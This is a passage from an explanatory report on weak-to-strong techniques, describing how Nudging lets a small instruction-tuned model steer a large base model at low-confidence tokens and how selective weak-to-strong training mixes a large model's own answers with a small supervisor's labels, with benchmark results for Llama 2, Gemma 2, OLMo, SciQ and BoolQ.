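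Burns and colleagues asked how a weaker party can supervise a stronger one that may be wrong. Weak-to-strong routing leaves that question open because its label-free score relies on the stronger model being mostly right.

### When the small model guides the large one

In some schemes, the small model influences what the large one writes. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) pairs a large base model, trained only to continue text, with a small model trained to follow instructions. The large model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. In their MentorCollab tests, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of trigger with the roles reversed, so the small model wrote by default.

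In one example, 43 students try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many did not make the cut. The 70-billion-parameter base model immediately gives a wrong number. When a 13-billion-parameter model supplies openings such as "So, let's", the base model works through the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17.

This works because instruction training changes relatively few tokens, and the base model's confidence tends to be low at those points. Fei and colleagues looked for positions where the instruction-trained version's most likely token was not among the base model's top three. More than 80 percent of these positions fell below a confidence threshold of 0.5, compared with only 11 percent of all positions. Many of the supplied words are connectives, which cause needless calls in other schemes but are useful here because they steer the large model toward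 explaining its reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

| Models | Large base model | Small instructed model | Both, with Nudging | Large instructed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The base models' scores are low partly because they often fail to follow the instructions, so the comparison with the large instructed models is more informative. The pairs came close to those models or slightly beat them. Nudging removes the need for instruction training of the large model, but it does not reduce the computation needed to write an answer. The large model still writes about 90 percent of the tokens, and an answer takes about 15 percent longer than with the base model alone.

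The small model can also guide the large one by supplying some of its training labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a large model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the large model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the small model's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

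With GPT-2 as the supervisor and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen as the student, this raised accuracy on the science questions of SciQ to 83.3 percent, from 77.9 percent when training on all the weak labels. Training on correct labels gave 93.4 percent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy rose from 65.9 to 68.6 percent, still far below the 89.9 percent reached with correct labels. The confidence term of Burns and colleagues lowered the BoolQ score to 62.2 percent, below the supervisor's 64.9 percent.

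The large model's estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly seems to matter most. In tests with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense reading questions, the full method recovered 45 percent of the gap. Without the estimate, it recovered 21 percent, the same as ordinary training on weak labels. But the large model needs correct answers from another dataset to learn to make the estimate, and if it wrongly estimates that it can answer a question, training reinforces the mistake.
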